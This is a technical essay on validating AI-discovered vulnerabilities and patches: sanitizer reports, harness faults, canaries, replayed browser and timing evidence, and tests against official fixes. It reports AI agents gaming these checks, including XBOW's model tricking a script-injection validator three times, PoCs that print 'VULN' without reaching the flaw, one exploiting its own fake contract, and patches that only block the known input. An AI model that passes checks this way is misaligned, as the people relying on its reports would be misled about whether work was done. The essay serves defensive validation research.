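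UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports operations whose results the C and C++ standards leave undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. Theori's system triggered such an overflow in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP after 40 minutes and about $4.25 of model use, although many hours of fuzzing had never done so. An overflow can make a program allocate a memory block of the wrong size, but it can also be harmless, so these reports need more interpretation than reports of out-of-bounds writes. KernelAddressSanitizer applies the same redzones, poisoning and delayed reuse to the memory of an operating-system kernel, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference.

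None of these tools detects a flaw in which every memory access is legal. A web shop that shows one customer's invoices to another has no memory error, and neither does an archive tool that unpacks a malicious file to whatever disk location the file specifies. The tools also miss some memory errors. If a record holds a name followed by an "is administrator" field, an overlong name can overwrite that field without going past the end of the record. AddressSanitizer can miss this because it doesn't normally put redzones between the fields of one record.

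### Crashes that are not vulnerabilities

Serebryany and colleagues wrote that AddressSanitizer has no false positives. They had seen and fixed some during development, for example when the compiler merged two small reads into a larger one that crossed the end of an object. In practice, a report is very strong evidence that the program made an invalid access. But the program under test includes the test harness, the small piece of code that passes the input to the software, and a bug in the harness may have caused the invalid access.

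*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the video library libaom. A model-written harness used the input to set one of two image formats, but always reserved memory for the smaller one. When the larger format was set, the encoder read past the end of the reserved memory. The sanitizer reported the error six functions deep inside libaom, in code that copies image data, so it looked like a fault in the library. PromeFuzz, an earlier system, used a language model to classify the crash from the call stack and a summary of the library's rules, and wrongly attributed it to libaom. The summary was accurate but left out the rule about image layouts that the harness had broken.

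Such mistakes are common. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, only 0.32% of the bugs PromeFuzz reported were genuine. Their own system inspects the values in memory at the time of the crash and looks up the library's rules for those objects. Of its 128 candidates, 102 were real bugs. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes another generator that found 15 real bugs and reported 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes came from calling a library's internal functions in the wrong state or with invalid arguments.

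Harnesses that people maintain are better, but they still contain errors. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 586 harnesses in use at OSS-Fuzz. The audit found 53 violations of the paper's rules for a correct harness, 45 of which maintainers had confirmed. A bad harness can hide real flaws as well as produce false ones. Repairing these harnesses exposed two bugs that the old versions had masked, one of which had been in OpenSSL for over 25 years.

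DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required each proof of vulnerability to show a problem in the source code under test, "not simply a problem in the harness". A reproducible crash that broke this rule earned no points but didn't count against the team's accuracy. That seems fair, since the organisers supplied the harnesses. A crash deserves more suspicion when the agent supplied the harness, and the pipeline should first try the input on the real program or through a harness that the project already maintains.

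Programs also abort on purpose when an assertion fails, meaning that a condition the developers expected to hold does not. A failed assertion usually indicates a bug, but whether it is a vulnerability depends on who can cause it. Letting a stranger stop a public server with one message is a denial of service, while a command-line tool that stops when its owner opens a broken file does little harm. DARPA deliberately used a simple definition in the final, where a vulnerability was anything that enabled a crash reachable from a harness, and the crash no longer had to come from a sanitizer. That rule is practical for a contest, but it would overcount security flaws in real software.

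libFuzzer, the fuzzing engine that the contest used, stops a program that exceeds a memory limit (2 GB by default) and saves the input as it would for a crash. The sanitizer makes this more likely because it increases memory use, by more than tenfold for a few small programs in the 2012 benchmarks. A pipeline should repeat such a run without the sanitizer, under a limit that resembles normal use, before it treats the result as a flaw.

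An attacker may also be unable to trigger a real memory error. Libraries often check data in their public functions and then pass it to internal functions that assume the checks have happened. A harness that calls an internal function directly can crash it with data that the public functions would have rejected. Sheng and colleagues therefore check whether a harness that uses only public functions, and uses them correctly, can cause a crash at the same place. If none can, they regard the crash as outside the threat model.

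Theori's experience with SQLite suggests how much these distinctions matter. In a practice round, the organisers supplied a harness that ran any database query it received. Theori's agents found many crashes in SQLite caused by bugs the organisers had not planted. Theori judged most of them not to be security critical, but at least two were, including the zip overflow above, and SQLite's developers fixed those in August 2025. An attacker would have to run their own query to exploit even these two, and many applications that use SQLite never allow that.

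### The before-and-after test

If a flaw already has a fix, the pipeline can build the versions just before and just after the fix, with the same sanitizer and harness, and run the input on both. The input should crash only the flawed version. A fault in the harness will usually crash both, and so will a script like the one in Chen's audit that passed an empty value to OpenSSL.

CyberGym applies this test to 1,507 cases from 188 projects, 1,368 of them from ARVO, according to the later version of its paper (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). OSS-Fuzz checks each project daily, so it can place a fix within a day. The researchers then ran a binary search over that day's commits to find the first version that the original input no longer crashed. An agent receives the flawed code and a short description of the flaw, and succeeds if its PoC triggers a sanitizer crash in the version before the fix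 but not in the version after it. The best success rate in the paper, 22%, comes from 2025 models, so it is a poor guide to how current models perform.

Across all the experiments, 759 inputs crashed the fixed versions, so under the rule none of them counted as reproducing the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues ran all 759 on the latest version of each program, and 35 still crashed it. They analysed the causes by hand, removed duplicates and were left with nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also compared the sanitizer reports with those from the original flaws and found 18 cases in which the official fix was incomplete. A pipeline should therefore keep an input that crashes the fixed version and run it on the current version.

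In those 18 cases, an agent could have reproduced the right flaw and still failed, because the supposedly fixed version still had the flaw. The researchers replaced each of these versions with the first one that fully fixed it. They also excluded cases in which the developers' note described several fixes, because if one change removes two flaws, an input that triggers either of them passes the test.

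*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang et al., 2025) is built from published CVEs in C and C++ projects, where the bug reports come from many people and the test inputs are often missing or wrong. It started with 898 candidates that had a sanitizer report. One agent built the software, a second found or wrote a PoC, and a third prepared the fix. Each agent received only the cases the previous one had completed, and their success rates were 81.7%, 39.4% and 69.2%, which left 200 cases. Scripts then checked that the PoC triggered a sanitizer error before the fix, that the fix could be applied, and that the error was gone afterwards. Seventeen cases failed these checks, and the researchers corrected them by working backwards from the official fix to a version that met all three conditions.

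When no official fix was usable, the third agent wrote one. This weakens the test, because a patch that deletes the whole feature would also stop the crash. Two of the researchers therefore read the patches and compared them with the official fixes.

*SEC-bench* counts an agent's PoC as a success only if it also produces the right type of error at the expected place. Li and colleagues' system triggered sanitizer crashes in 67 of 190 *SEC-bench* tasks, but only 55 matched the target flaw. Most of the other 12 had a different type of error, such as a heap overflow where the target was a memory leak. Accepting any crash as confirmation would have meant confirming the wrong flaw in up to 18% of the 67 cases. The true share may be lower because one flaw can cause different crashes, so a strict match may reject some good reproductions.

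### When there is no fix

For a new flaw, other comparisons can partly serve the same purpose. The checker changes one thing and tests whether the crash changes as it should if the claim is true.

| Comparison | Expected result | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A control input on the same build | No crash | A broken build or harness |
| The same input on a version without the suspect code | No crash | A cause elsewhere in the program |
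| The same data through the program's public interface | The same error at the same place | Misuse by the harness, or code out of reach |
| The same input after a trial fix for the stated cause | No crash | A wrong explanation of the cause |

DARPA used the second comparison in its "delta-scan" challenges, which gave teams a program and a proposed change to it. A crash counted only if it occurred after the change and not before. This suits a pipeline that checks new code as developers submit it, but it is less practical for older code. The nine new flaws found through CyberGym's failed reproductions had been present for at least 969 days on average, and a version from before such a flaw was introduced may be hard to build or may not accept the same input.

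A trial fix comes closest to the original test. If the agent blames a missing length check, someone can add that check and repeat the run to see whether the crash stops. But the agent shouldn't write the fix alone, because a change that only rejects this one input would also stop the crash while leaving the flaw in place.

Some human analysis will probably still be necessary. Wang and colleagues also ran agents on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56, from which the researchers confirmed seven and 22 distinct new vulnerabilities. Both models caused more than twice as many crashes as there were confirmed vulnerabilities, but the difference includes duplicates, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

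### Anthropic's crash pipeline

In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described a search for new flaws that used the same kind of evidence. They gave the model Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual machine with current open-source projects, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them. They focused on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to validate. The pipeline checked for crashes and used address sanitizers to catch memory errors that did not crash the program. Claude then criticised the remaining cases, removed duplicates and reranked them. Anthropic's security researchers validated each finding in the first round and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers joined as the number of findings grew. By February 2026 the team had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities.

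A flaw can be much harder to find than to check, as an overflow in CGIF, a library for making GIF images, shows. CGIF's code relied on compressed data never being larger than the original. Claude worked out that the compression method sometimes inserts an extra "clear" code when its table of patterns fills up, and built an input whose compressed output was too large for its block of memory. A fuzzer could have run every line of the library without hitting the right sequence. Once the input existed, a single run with a sanitizer could confirm the overflow.

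The human checks make the 500 findings much more credible than a count of sanitizer reports would be. Carlini and colleagues designed the process to keep false positives low, but they didn't say how many crashes were discarded, so the confirmation rate can't be calculated. The figure also doesn't estimate the total number of serious flaws in those projects. Looking for memory corruption leaves out logic errors, such as a missing permission check, where the program keeps running normally while doing something it should not. It also leaves out most flaws in software written in languages that manage memory automatically, such as Python or Java. If confirmation depends on a sanitizer report, such claims can never pass, and anyone who chooses between agents by their confirmed findings will favour those that look only for memory errors.

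## Confirming exploits that do not cause a crash

When an exploit doesn't cause a crash, a pipeline needs to check for some other effect that only a working exploit could have produced. Asking the agent whether it succeeded is unreliable, even if the agent can run commands. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, describes an agent that seemed to have read a server's password file but had actually read the one on its own machine, because of a quoting mistake in its command.

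Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, attacks that a system's owner has authorised. Real vulnerabilities are so rare that most of the findings a model accepted would be false, so XBOW uses ordinary code to check findings where it can. Some of its validators look for a canary that the tester has planted. Others replay evidence from the agent, such as a web address or a pair of requests, and check what happens.

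### Canaries

The right place for a canary depends on what the agent claims an attacker can do.

| Claimed ability | Where the tester puts the canary |
|---|---|
| Read the server's files or run commands on it | A file such as /flag.txt, outside the folders that the web server publishes |
| Insert commands into database queries (SQL injection) | A database table made for the test |
| Make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf (server-side request forgery) | A small web server that only machines on the target's internal network can reach |
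| See another user's or an administrator's data | A private profile field or a restricted page |

For example, an XBOW agent found a request forgery flaw in Apache Druid, an analytics database. Druid built an internal address by joining fixed text to text from the visitor's request. The agent supplied text that changed which machine the address pointed to, so Druid fetched the canary from the internal server and returned it.

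All of these canaries need the cooperation of whoever runs the target. That's easy for open-source software, because the tester can run a private copy. A script can plant the first three kinds, but someone who understands the application has to choose where to put the fourth.

An agent has essentially no chance of guessing a good canary. XBOW uses a GUID, a standard identifier that has 122 random bits when randomly generated. An agent that made a billion guesses a second for a century would have less than one chance in 10^18 of finding it. The agent is much more likely to come across the canary by accident in its instructions, a settings file or a log. If it then submitted the string, it would appear to have broken in.

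The testing system should therefore hold only a hash of the canary, because the canary is practically impossible to recover from its hash. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the part of the system that coordinates a test receives only the canary's location and hash. When an agent submits a string, the system hashes it and compares that hash with the stored one. The customer should also keep the canary out of error messages and any source code given to XBOW, and replace it after each test.

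Hashing protects a canary only if the canary is random. XBOW's example of a canary for a custom location is an administrator's e-mail address that begins with "admin-2". An agent that had seen similar addresses could guess this one without getting past any defence.

A canary can also give the wrong result if the tester sets up the target badly. XBOW's agents often "solved" targets by logging in with the default administrator password or by attacking unnecessarily exposed network ports. Those are faults in the test environment, much like a bug in a fuzzing harness. If the canary is in the wrong place or has the wrong file permissions, real exploits fail, so XBOW gives the customer a command that checks the canary before the test begins.

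Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that canaries in an application are suited to detecting breaches of confidentiality. An exploit that changes data needs a different check. *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks for eight effects. To confirm an unauthorised database change, it checks whether a particular row now has the intended value. To confirm that an exploit ran commands, it waits for the target to connect to a listener, a program that only accepts incoming connections. The agent works on a separate machine and has no access to the listener's port, because otherwise it could open the connection itself. The system produced confirmed exploits for 10 of 25 published web flaws, including four that previously had no public exploit.

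Checks that look for lasting effects must also start without traces of earlier attempts. Otherwise, a file created by the first attempt could make the second look successful. The system in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) therefore deletes such traces before each test of whether an attacker can run commands.

### Evidence that ordinary code can replay

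Companies with bug bounties rarely plant canaries for outside testers, so XBOW needed checks that work without canaries. A traditional scanner sends fixed attacks and looks for fixed signs of success. Because a language model is more flexible, the validator can require a specific kind of evidence and let the agent work out how to produce it on a particular site.

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in pages that a trusted site sends to other people. The agent submits a web address and, if the flaw appears only after login, a saved browser session. The validator opens the address in a browser that runs without a window. It checks that a pop-up dialog appears with an agreed message and that a page belonging to the target opened it.

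Another flaw, the open redirect, lets an attacker write a link to a trusted site that forwards the visitor elsewhere, which is useful for phishing. The check uses the same browser and passes if the first address belongs to the target and the last belongs to a domain XBOW specified.

For SQL injection, the agent submits two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. The validator sends both and times the replies. If the site normally answers in 0.3 seconds, the replies should take about 1.3 and 5.3 seconds. A busy server could also cause one slow reply, so the validator should repeat the pair several times in a random order. It should also check that the requests differ only in the length of the pause, since an agent could otherwise pair a quick page with a slow one.

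Many sites keep copies of their pages in a cache and serve them to later visitors. The cache matches a new request to a stored copy by comparing some parts of the request and ignoring others. If an ignored part can cause an error, an attacker may be able to make the cache store the error page and serve it to everyone. For the cache check, the agent submits a normal request, the name of the ignored part and a value that causes the error.

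1. The validator sends the normal request ten times to learn what the usual response looks like, and disregards responses that vary.
2. It sends the request with the agent's value, which should return an error.
3. It sends the request without that value. If the error page still comes back, the cache has stored it.

The validator adds random text to its requests so that it doesn't accidentally block real visitors.

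These four checks require only the owner's permission to test. Dolan-Gavitt expects somewhat more false alarms when a validator has to use rules of thumb, as it does for file reads, SQL injection and request forgery on targets without a canary.

The designer of a validator for file-read flaws can choose between a loose test and a strict one. The loose test requires a request that returns /etc/passwd, the list of user accounts on a Unix-like system. Most real file-read flaws can pass this test, but so can a page that displays a sample of such a file. The strict test requires a script that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. The validator can then choose the file after the agent has submitted the script, which makes the result much harder to fake. But the strict test rejects real flaws that expose only one folder or one type of file, and it may reject others because the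 agent wrote a poor script.

*Antiproof* uses a challenge-response protocol, in which a proof counts only if it answers a challenge from the checking code. The system first requires evidence of the bug in isolation, then an exploit that gives an attacker a new ability on a realistic installation. A scan of 50 widely used systems produced 510 such exploits. The researchers had time to choose only 100 for manual review and disclosure, so confidence in the other 410 depends on the automated checks.

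### Three false passes

Although the script-injection check is simple, XBOW's model satisfied it three times without finding a flaw.

The first time, the validator did not check what type of address the agent had submitted. Browsers can open addresses that begin with "http", but they can also run some addresses directly as scripts. The agent submitted one of those, and the dialog appeared without any involvement from the target site. The validator had required the dialog to appear but had not checked that the target site caused it.

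In the second case, XBOW had disabled the browser's same-origin policy, which normally stops a script from one site from interfering with another site's pages. Without it, the model could rewrite the browser's history, so the validator could no longer rely on the browser to identify which site opened the dialog. A real victim's browser would have blocked this. A validator therefore needs to keep the protections a real user would have, especially those its verdict depends on.

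The third false pass occurred because XBOW accepted a message in the browser's console, a log that developers use, as an alternative to a dialog. XBOW allowed this to avoid missing real flaws, since web application firewalls often block the command that opens a dialog. But a console message is weaker evidence, because a page may log part of a visitor's input as plain text without running it as code.

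Pipeline builders can keep every false pass they discover and test the validator against all of them whenever they change it. They should also include harmless pages that log or display the visitor's input.

### The Docker Hub campaign

XBOW tested its validators on a large scale with software from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs that need little set-up to run. It collected data on about 25 million repositories and ranked them by how likely they were to contain a realistic web application, using their downloads, stars, last update and size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged whether the contents looked like a mature web application and whether the planned attacks made sense for it.

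XBOW then planted canaries in the selected images and attacked each image 100 times for each of four types of flaw:

- reading files or running commands
- SQL injection, if the application used a database
- script injection
- server-side request forgery

The agents received the image's files because they find more flaws when they can read the source code. XBOW also changed default passwords and opened only the ports that the application needed.

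By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting to be reported. Twenty-two had CVE numbers, and most of the others were waiting for one. Finding the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate. The maintainers of the mapping software MapProxy had not replied after 90 days about a file-read flaw.

Reflected script injection, in which a site repeats part of a request back to the visitor as code, made up 46.0% of the reported flaws. Stored script injection made up 5.7% and open redirects 9.2%. XBOW checks all three classes in a browser, and together they made up about 61% of the reports. Flaws that let an attacker run commands made up 6.3%, and SQL injection 0.6% (one report). Most of the campaign's results therefore depended on replayed evidence, which is easier to fake than a canary.

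### Why a printed success message proves little

Watching the target and ignoring the PoC's output is easy with a web server, because the server can run on a separate machine. This is useful even with scripts that weren't written to cheat. An example script in *Ulysses* treats any reply as a success unless it contains one particular error message, but the verdict comes from the listener.

Libraries are harder to test this way. A PoC for a library is usually a program that loads the library and calls its functions, so the PoC can cause the expected effect itself. For example, if the exploit is supposed to create a file, the PoC can create that file without using the vulnerability.

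*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das et al., 2026) measured how often this kind of PoC only appears to work. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or the smaller open-weight model gpt-oss-20b received the source code of Java projects with 20 known flaws and were asked to write programs that exploited them. A PoC passed the basic runtime checks if it finished without an error and printed "VULN". The instructions said the program should print this marker only after checking for the expected effect. Each run allowed up to ten rounds of feedback.

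In some runs the agent also received a trace, a possible path through the code from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, and the PoC also had to reach the end of that path. Afterwards the researchers re-ran each PoC that had passed, recorded which lines it executed, and checked whether any of them were in the method known to contain the flaw.

| Setting | Runs | Met the runtime checks | Reached the vulnerable code | Passes that missed it |
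|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trace | 60 | 52 | 22 | 58% |
| With a trace | 278 | 64 | 43 | 33% |
| All | 338 | 116 | 65 | 44% |

So 51 of the 116 apparent successes never reached the vulnerable code. The other 65 covered 12 of the 20 flaws. Without traces, gpt-oss-20b passed the runtime checks for 18 flaws, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 passed for 17 each, so comparing the models by their printed markers would have ranked gpt-oss-20b first. But it reached the vulnerable code for only five flaws, compared with eight for Claude Sonnet 4 and nine for GPT-5.

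Gezgin and colleagues examined the failures by hand. One PoC, for a flaw in the archive-unpacking library plexus-archiver, contained its own unsafe unpacking routine and attacked that instead of the library's code. Another, for a flaw in the communication framework Apache Dubbo, printed a success message even after its own check had failed. A third was supposed to create a file by injecting a command, but it created the file through normal use of the library. Other failures began earlier, with a vague description of the flaw or the wrong trace.

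Traces seem to help, but Gezgin and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, since a trace both informs the agent and adds a condition to the check. The condition can be a poor one. For an SQL injection flaw in the development platform JeecgBoot, the selected trace ended where a filter logs a suspected attack, so a PoC could reach the end of the trace with an attack that the filter had flagged.

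Some of the 65 may not be working exploits, because a PoC that made a harmless call to the vulnerable method and then printed the marker would pass both tests. The models are also old, and newer ones may produce more correct PoCs. But the marker would be no better as evidence, because the PoC being tested is what prints it.

A validator can make exploits harder to fake by checking what caused the effect. To confirm command injection, the system in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) requires the library's function to appear in the call stack when the command runs. It also rejects any PoC whose code runs commands directly.

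*SmartPoC* (2025) describes similar precautions for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. A PoC can falsely pass the check by redefining a key function of the contract. The system cleans up each PoC before running it and bases its verdict on what happens during the run. Experts agreed with 98.32% of its confirmations on one dataset and 98.65% on another. According to the paper, subtle changes to the contract could still escape the checks.

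### The developer's patch as an oracle

The before-and-after test for crashes also works for other flaws that developers have fixed, but without a sanitizer the PoC has to define the harmful effect. *PoCo* (Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues, 2026) did this for 23 flaws in smart contracts. An agent read an auditor's description of each flaw and wrote a test meant to demonstrate it, which had to include assertions about the harmful result.

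For example, one contract's documentation listed a fee of 0.0025 ether for a type of short loan, but the contract charged only 25 wei (one ether is 10^18 wei). A PoC could take out such a loan and assert that the fee was 25 wei. That assertion holds on the flawed contract and fails once the developers correct the fee.

Three models each attempted all 23 flaws, for a total of 69 attempts. In 50 of them, the PoC compiled and all its assertions held on the flawed contract. Andersson and colleagues then ran those 50 PoCs on the patched contracts.

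| Result on the patched contract | Verdict | PoCs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one assertion failed | Correct | 32 |
| Every assertion still held | Incorrect | 12 |
| The PoC no longer compiled | Inconclusive | 6 |

The six inconclusive PoCs called functions whose parameters the patch had changed. The researchers checked them by hand and judged all six correct. Even with those six counted as correct, nearly a quarter of the 50 PoCs that appeared to work did not demonstrate the right flaw.

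Testing a PoC against the patched contract also catches one that exploits an imitation of the contract. In a comparison run with a simpler system, OpenAI's o3 model wrote its own flawed contract, named "BuggyAuctioneer", and exploited that. Patching the real contract did not change the result, so the test correctly classed the PoC as incorrect.

Andersson and colleagues describe two risks. The test can reject a correct PoC if the developers' patch is incomplete, as some patches in CyberGym were. It can also accept a PoC that never triggers the flaw. For example, an exploit may require steps A and B, but the PoC performs only A. If the patch blocks A, an assertion fails and the PoC appears correct.

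To reduce these risks, the researchers chose patches that the projects' own maintainers had adopted and that changed only the code around the flaw. They also compared six PoCs with those that human auditors had written for the same flaws, and found all six correct. This result is reassuring, but the sample was small and included only PoCs that the test had already accepted, so it provides little evidence of whether the test wrongly rejects valid ones.

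A pipeline can't use this test for its first verdict on a new flaw, but it can store the PoC and run it again when the maintainers release a fix. The results would also show how often the pipeline's other validators had accepted a bad PoC.

### When the rules are unclear

A validator can confirm that an agent read a file, but not whether the software's owner meant to allow it. Dolan-Gavitt points out that many web applications for home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the device. An agent can recover a canary through such an application without exploiting anything.

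XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports that the company's system submitted nearly 1,060 findings to the bug bounty platform HackerOne, after automated validation and a review by its security team. Companies had resolved 130 and accepted another 303 for further handling, but 209 were marked "informative", which generally means no action is needed. Many of those 209 went to companies whose rules excluded flaws in other suppliers' software or types of flaw such as cache poisoning. The reported behaviour may well have been real in most of these cases, but the validators did not test whether the company would count it as a vulnerability.

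Confirmation is hardest for flaws in business logic, the rules about who may do what and in what order. A common example is the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user changes a number in a web address and receives another customer's invoice. The server's reply looks normal and would be correct if the two people shared an account. Canaries can help if someone knows where the permission boundaries are. XBOW planted some by hand in Redmine, a project-management program, and its agent found a way around the permission checks.

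By 2026, XBOW was using AI agents to validate many of the flaws that ordinary code could not. XBOW's *Vulnerability classification* lists 15 classes of flaw that have a non-AI validator and 39 that an AI agent validates, including IDORs and business logic errors. Another nine are informational, and XBOW doesn't try to exploit them. Ciccone (2026) writes in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* that most of XBOW's checks are deterministic, which is consistent with these counts if most findings fall into the 15 classes with non-AI validators.

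Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"*, explains how XBOW validates IDORs. At first, a model listed arguments for and against each finding and then decided whether it was valid. This worked better than expected, but the model had no information about how the application was supposed to behave. XBOW then added agents that log in as different kinds of user, browse without attacking anything and record what each kind of user can and cannot do. The validator now compares each finding with those records. Muñoz says false positives dropped significantly but gives no figures.

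The records describe what the application allows, which may differ from what its owner intended. If an ordinary user can already see everyone's invoices through the menus, an agent learning normal behavior may record this as normal. For other kinds of business logic, XBOW compares findings with a threat model, which describes what needs protection and from whom. An AI model generates that description too, so it can contain the same sort of mistake.

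There is little independent evidence on how accurate such validators are. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and Melo (2026) used 30 published cases to test a system for finding access-control flaws. The system flagged 19 of the cases, or 17 counting only those where it did not also flag the fixed version. A language model confirmed 51% of all the system's findings, but that figure depends on the model's judgement of what each application should allow.

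Researchers who control the application can avoid much of this uncertainty by first writing down the rule that an exploit would break. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) checks for forbidden reads and writes mainly by inspecting the database directly. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) specifies the user, the protected object, the rule and the effect that would violate it, and hides from the agent the code that checks for that effect. It also confirms that the check is negative before the attack, turns positive when a known exploit runs on the flawed version, and stays negative when the same exploit runs on the patched version.

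An owner can similarly prepare a check for the rule "customers may read only their own invoices" before a test, by setting up two customer accounts and putting a canary in an invoice that belongs to one of them. If the agent has access only to the other account and returns the canary, ordinary code can confirm the violation.

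## Testing candidate patches

A candidate patch has to remove the flaw and leave the rest of the software working. The pipeline already has a PoC, so the easiest test for removal is to check that the PoC now fails, but a patch can pass this test without removing the flaw. In DARPA's altered copy of curl, a patch that rejected lines of exactly 200 characters would stop a PoC that sends a 200-character line, but long lines of any other length would still overflow the block. Agents rarely write patches this crude, but many of their patches also stop the PoC without fully removing the flaw.

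### The order of the tests

A pipeline can run its tests roughly in order of the resources they need. For each test, the last column gives a bad patch for the curl flaw that could pass it.

| Test | Question | Bad patch that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the patched program compile? | Changes only a comment |
| PoC | Does the known input still trigger the flaw? | Rejects lines of exactly 200 characters |
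| Revert | Does the flaw return when the patch is removed? | Ignores this kind of line altogether |
| Old regression tests | Does the program still do what its tests checked before? | Ignores this kind of line, if no old test uses one |
| Developer's test | Does the program behave as the maintainers intended on inputs close to the bug? | Allows 64 characters, which leaves no room for the zero byte that ends a text in C, if the test tries only 20 and 200 |
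| Variant inputs | Do other inputs that trigger the same flaw still work? | Silently cuts long lines short, where curl should report an error |
| Fresh attack | Can an attacker who has the patched code get around the patch? | Has a gap that the attacker doesn't find in the time allowed |

The pipeline should start each test from a clean copy of the source code and apply only the agent's changes to the program. It should use its own copies of the PoC and the tests, since an agent can edit or delete a test as easily as it can edit the program. Many projects have tests that fail for unrelated reasons, so a failure should count against a patch only if it does not occur on the unpatched version.

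The pipeline must separate inconclusive runs from real results when it tests a patch, as it does when it re-runs a claim. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) classes failed builds, missing harnesses and timeouts as inconclusive, because otherwise a patch that broke the harness would look like a success. Intermittent flaws also need repeated runs, because they may not appear for several runs even without a patch.

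### The revert test

When a PoC stops working after a patch, the patch may not be the reason. The server may have failed to start, or a library may have changed since the pipeline confirmed the claim. The revert test checks whether the patch made the PoC fail.

1. The pipeline builds the patched program, runs the PoC and sees no effect.
2. It removes the patch, rebuilds with the same scripts on the same machine and runs the same PoC. The effect must return.
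3. It restores the patch and confirms that the effect is gone again.

If the effect doesn't return in the second step, something other than the patch stopped it, so the first step's result isn't evidence about the patch. For an intermittent flaw, the pipeline should run the test the same number of times with and without the patch.

Agents' patches often contain several edits, and the pipeline can also remove these one at a time and rerun the PoC. If removing an edit doesn't change the result, the edit may protect another route to the flaw, or it may not belong in a security fix. New tests that come with a patch should also be run with and without it, since a test that passes both times is no evidence that the flaw is gone.

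The revert test establishes that the patch stops the PoC, but it doesn't show how. Deleting the whole feature would pass.

### Two patches for one crash

Two patches can pass the same tests and behave differently. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) shows this with a bug in PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints. One endpoint can be a number and the other text, so range(9.9, '0') should convert the text to a number and count down from 9.9 to 0.9.

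PHP gives each type of value an internal numeric code. To check whether both endpoints were text, the flawed version added their codes and compared the sum with twice the code for text. But the code for a decimal number is one below the code for text, and the code for an array is one above it, so these two codes add up to the same total. The call range(9.9, []), where [] is an empty array, therefore passed the check. PHP then treated a value that wasn't text as text, and crashed.

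PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the two types. A more defensive patch keeps the sum and adds a check, just before the dangerous access, that raises an error unless both endpoints are text.

| Test | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|
| range(9.9, []) no longer crashes | Pass | Pass |
| PHP's existing regression tests | Pass | Pass |
| range(9.9, '0') returns the right list | Pass | Fail |

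The defensive patch rejects a call that PHP is supposed to accept. The existing tests didn't cover that call, but the developers added a test for it along with their fix. A reviewer who knew only that the crash had stopped might well prefer the defensive patch, because it looks more cautious.

### The Northwestern study

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University repeated this comparison on 112 past security bugs from 84 projects in C or C++, Go and Rust. They chose only bugs whose official fix came with a new or substantially changed test. Each official fix had to build, stop the PoC in ten runs, and pass both the old regression tests and the developer's test. An agent then wrote its own patch for each bug, using a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project. The researchers ran the same set-up with three Claude models.

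| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed old regression tests | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 109 (97.3%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 106 (94.6%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 106 (94.6%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the test the maintainers had written for their own fix. The old regression tests were little help in spotting these patches, since a patch that changed nothing would pass nearly all of those tests.

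From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the developer's-test rate rose by 17 percentage points and the PoC rate by 12.5. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the developer's-test rate is improving much more slowly. That rate is still much lower than the PoC rate, though.

The third of patches that failed may also not all have left a hole. PHP's defensive patch fails the developer's test but stops the bad memory access. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for the PHP case, where an unwelcome error message is better than a crash. It fits patches that leave another route to the flaw open, but the study doesn't report how many of the 33 did so.

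Some of the developers' tests may also be too narrow. For example, if a test expects particular wording in an error message, a sound patch with different wording will fail. The sample favours well-maintained projects, and the models may have seen some of the official fixes in training. Small differences between models may be due to chance, but a 30-point gap is unlikely to be.

Two further experiments with Sonnet 4.0 show that the PoC rate can change substantially with the information the agent is given. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, telling the agent how to build and test the project raised the number of patches that stopped the PoC from 18 to 23, and the number that passed the developer's test from seven to nine. On the 62 Go bugs, where a PoC is a short readable program, showing it to the agent raised the number of patches that stopped the PoC from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the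 developer's test only from 26 to 30. Seeing the PoC therefore made the agent much better at stopping it but only slightly better at fixing the bug as the developers would. For C and C++, where most PoCs are unreadable binary files, showing the agent the file changed neither number.

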